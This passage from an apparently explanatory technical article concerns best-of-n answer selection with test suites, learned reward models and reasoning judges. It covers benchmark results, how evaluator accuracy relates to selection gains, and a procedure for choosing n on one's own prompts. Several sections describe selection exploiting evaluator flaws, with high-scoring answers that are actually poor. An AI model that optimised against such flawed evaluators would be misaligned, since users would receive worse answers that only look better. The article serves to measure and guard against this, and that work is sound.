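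For code, the developer can combine a program that runs tests with a learned evaluator that reads the patch. In the *R2E-Gym* experiment, the combination resolved 51% of issues, while either alone resolved 42–43%.

The gain is easiest to explain with odds. In the earlier example, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers raised the odds of a right one from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%. If right patches get a high learned score four times as often as wrong ones, a high score on top of passing the tests raises the odds to 40:4, or 91%. A high score alone would give only 50%.

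The multiplication is valid only if the two verifiers' errors are unrelated among wrong patches. If the wrong patches that pass the tests also get high learned scores, the second factor shrinks towards 1 and the result stays near 71%. A developer can check this by comparing the learned scores of right and wrong patches that pass the tests.

Stroebl and colleagues found that incorrect programs that passed weak tests tended to be harder to read than correct ones. A learned evaluator that rewards readable code might therefore help after tests have removed most of the incorrect programs, though rewarding polish without those tests may be harmful. None of these experiments directly tested running the tests first and then the evaluator.

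### Judges that reason before grading

A judge that works through a problem before grading could in principle find an error that a reward model misses. *RewardBench 2* tests both kinds of evaluator on the same questions. In most of its six domains, the evaluator must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that reasons before it responds, led the listed evaluators on mathematics but not overall.

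| Evaluator | Average | Mathematics | Factual accuracy | Staying on topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1% | 77.6% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 89.8% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 74.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |

Gemini's lead on mathematics is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. But we can't conclude from the table that reasoning caused the lead, because Gemini also differs from the Skywork model in size and training. The judges also had a small advantage, since the benchmark's developers tried two ways of prompting each one and reported the better result. All three evaluators date from 2025, and newer judges may do better.

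Judges can also receive written guidance, which *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) calls a "skill". The paper uses 500 *RewardBench 2* cases to develop the guidance and the other 1,263 to test it, which guards against guidance that only suits the examples it came from. But in both works the four answers may come from different models, and Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges use differences in style to tell such answers apart. A good result therefore doesn't establish that a judge can choose well among 64 answers from one model. Judging can also take a lot of computation, because a judge that reasons at length about each candidate may write more text than the base model did.

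### Why equal accuracy can give unequal results

Developers usually compare evaluators by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. If quality and error are independent and normal, accuracy determines the result of selection completely. An evaluator with accuracy A then has a correlation with quality of

ρ = sin(π · (A − ½)),

and best-of-n achieves the fraction ρ of a perfect evaluator's gain at every n. An accuracy of 60% gives 31% of the gain, 75% gives 71%, and 90% gives 95%. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write the same relation as an integral and solve it numerically, though it has this simpler form.

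With other kinds of error, accuracy doesn't measure where in the ranking the mistakes are. In the earlier worked example, the evaluator ranked the lower 95% of answers perfectly but put answers worth 0.2 at the top. An evaluator with the reverse defect would rank the upper 95% perfectly but put answers worth 0.8 in the bottom 5%. Both evaluators order about 92% of pairs correctly.

| n | Quality, defect at the top | Quality, defect at the bottom |
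| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.23 | 0.98 |

The second evaluator wrongly rejects some good answers, which costs almost nothing when there are plenty of others.

Wen and colleagues looked for such differences in real reward models. They trained ten from the same Llama model, each on data with a different share of flipped labels. They used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the gain from best-of-n selection with the gold model remained when the proxy made the selection instead. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.75 with proxy accuracy, but proxies with similar accuracy could still differ a good deal. As n grew, quality hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another.

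Accuracy also correlated more strongly with selection results when both were measured on the same kind of question. For selection on mathematics, the correlation was 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics questions and 0.24 with accuracy on code questions. For selection on code, it was 0.72 with accuracy on code questions and 0.46 with accuracy on mathematics questions.

For the same total number of answers, tests with about five answers per question generally predicted selection performance better than tests with more questions but only two answers to each, although the advantage shrank as the tests grew. Comparing several answers to one question is closer to what best-of-n does.

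### How well accuracy predicts selection in practice

The correlation of 0.87 between *RewardBench 2* scores and best-of-16 results is higher than the one Wen and colleagues found. It was measured across 113 reward models of widely varying quality, which makes prediction easier, but a developer usually chooses among a few good ones. If best-of-16 results scatter around the trend by about the same amount at every benchmark score, the correlation drops to about 0.5 among reward models whose benchmark scores vary only a third as much.

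Scores on the separate domains are more useful to a developer than the average score. Factual accuracy scores correlated most strongly with best-of-16 results overall, and mathematics scores predicted selection results on mathematics and code especially well. No domain's scores predicted results as well on IFEval or on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

Benchmark scores are less useful for choosing a reward model to train against. In 17 training runs reported in *RewardBench 2*, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, as long as they came from the same family as the model being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after training.

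Gui and colleagues give the best evidence that plain accuracy can be enough to detect harmful selection. They measured accuracy on the same 32 answers per prompt that the reward models then chose among, and compared it with their own measure, the average quality of the top four answers relative to all 32. They used both to predict when a cap on n would clearly help on held-out prompts. Their measure had an AUC of 0.983 and plain accuracy had 0.972, a difference well within the margin of error. The AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random case that needed a cap above a random one that didn't.

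Only nine of the 130 cases needed a cap, and eight of those were on the MBPP+ programming tasks, where the failing reward models were poor at ranking programs in general. An accuracy check would not detect an evaluator that is accurate overall but wrong about the outputs it scores highest, like the one in the worked example. These data contained no such evaluator.

Measuring the evaluator's accuracy is therefore a sensible first step. It needs only two labelled answers per prompt, one right and one wrong, and with 400 such pairs the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. If accuracy on the developer's own task is near 50%, there is little reason to continue. If it is well above that, the developer still has to choose n.

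### A test on one's own answers

The test needs a base model, an evaluator, a few hundred typical prompts and a trustworthy way to label quality.

1. Sample K answers to each prompt, with the same settings that the product will use. K must be at least as large as the largest n under consideration.
2. Score every answer, passing text to the evaluator in exactly the format that the product will use.
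3. Label the true quality of the answers by a measure that the evaluator did not use, such as an answer key, a separate set of unit tests or an expert who cannot see the scores.
4. Sort the answers to each prompt by score. Average the quality of all the lowest-ranked answers across prompts, then all the second-lowest, and so on, to get r₁ to r_K. Where scores tie, give each tied answer the average quality of its group.
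5. For each n up to K, calculate V(n) = Σ r_j · C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n), summing over j from n to K. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
6. Do steps 4 and 5 on half of the prompts and pick the n with the highest V(n).
7. Calculate V(n) for that n on the other half and compare it with V(1), the quality of a single random answer. Then swap the halves and repeat.

Suppose K is 8 and the average quality at each rank, from the lowest score to the highest, is 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.60 and 0.42.

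| n | V(n) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.512 |
| 6 | 0.466 |
| 8 | 0.420 |

The best choice is n = 2, and from n = 6 onwards selection is worse than taking a single answer. The evaluator is useful over most of the ranking, but the answers it scores highest are poor. The results for n = 2 and n = 3 are so close that their order might well differ between the two halves, but this would not matter.

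To judge whether the gain is real or due to luck in the first half, the developer can calculate V(n) − V(1) for each prompt in the second half. The average difference should be at least two standard errors above zero. If it isn't, the test gives no good reason to generate more than one sample per prompt.

### How large the pool must be

Testing the evaluator with more answers per prompt can reveal failures that occur only at higher scores. The top-scoring answer in a pool of 32 represents roughly the top 3% of what the base model writes. If the evaluator fails only on the highest-scoring 1 in 1,000 answers, the developer needs on the order of 1,000 answers per prompt to notice. More prompts can't make up for a small pool, because the highest-scoring of 32 answers will usually fall below the range where the evaluator fails.

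Testing on more prompts makes smaller changes detectable. Gui and colleagues measured a loss of 5.9 percentage points for Eurus-RM-7B on about 500 prompts with 32 answers each, and the margin of error was about 4 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so establishing a loss of one point would take roughly 8,000 prompts.

A pool of 500 prompts with 32 answers each contains 16,000 answers. Labelling them is cheap if a program can do it but expensive if it takes experts. To save work, the developer can label all the answers in the upper half of each prompt's ranking and only a few random ones from the lower half. The best-scoring of n answers drawn from the 32 comes from the lower half only about once in 800 draws when n is 8, and about once in 20 when n is 4. The few labels from the lower half are enough to estimate the average needed for V(1)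 and for small n. The labellers should see the answers in random order, so that they cannot guess which ones scored well.

### Limits of the test

The test gives no information about n above K, even if the measured curve rises steadily. It also cannot detect errors that the labels share with the evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this in their training runs, where their larger reward model, trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, detected fewer declines in quality than PaLM 2 did. If the evaluator was trained on people's preferences and the labels are also preferences, both may favor confident mistakes. Labels from an answer key or a check against sources avoid that particular problem.

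The result applies to one combination of base model, evaluator, format and type of prompt. Eurus's results on MBPP+ depended on which model had written the programs, so a developer who changes the base model should repeat the test even if the evaluator stays the same. An average over all prompts can also hide a group on which selection does harm, such as questions that contain a false belief. Checking each group separately requires enough prompts in each, and it will miss harm to any group that nobody thought to separate.
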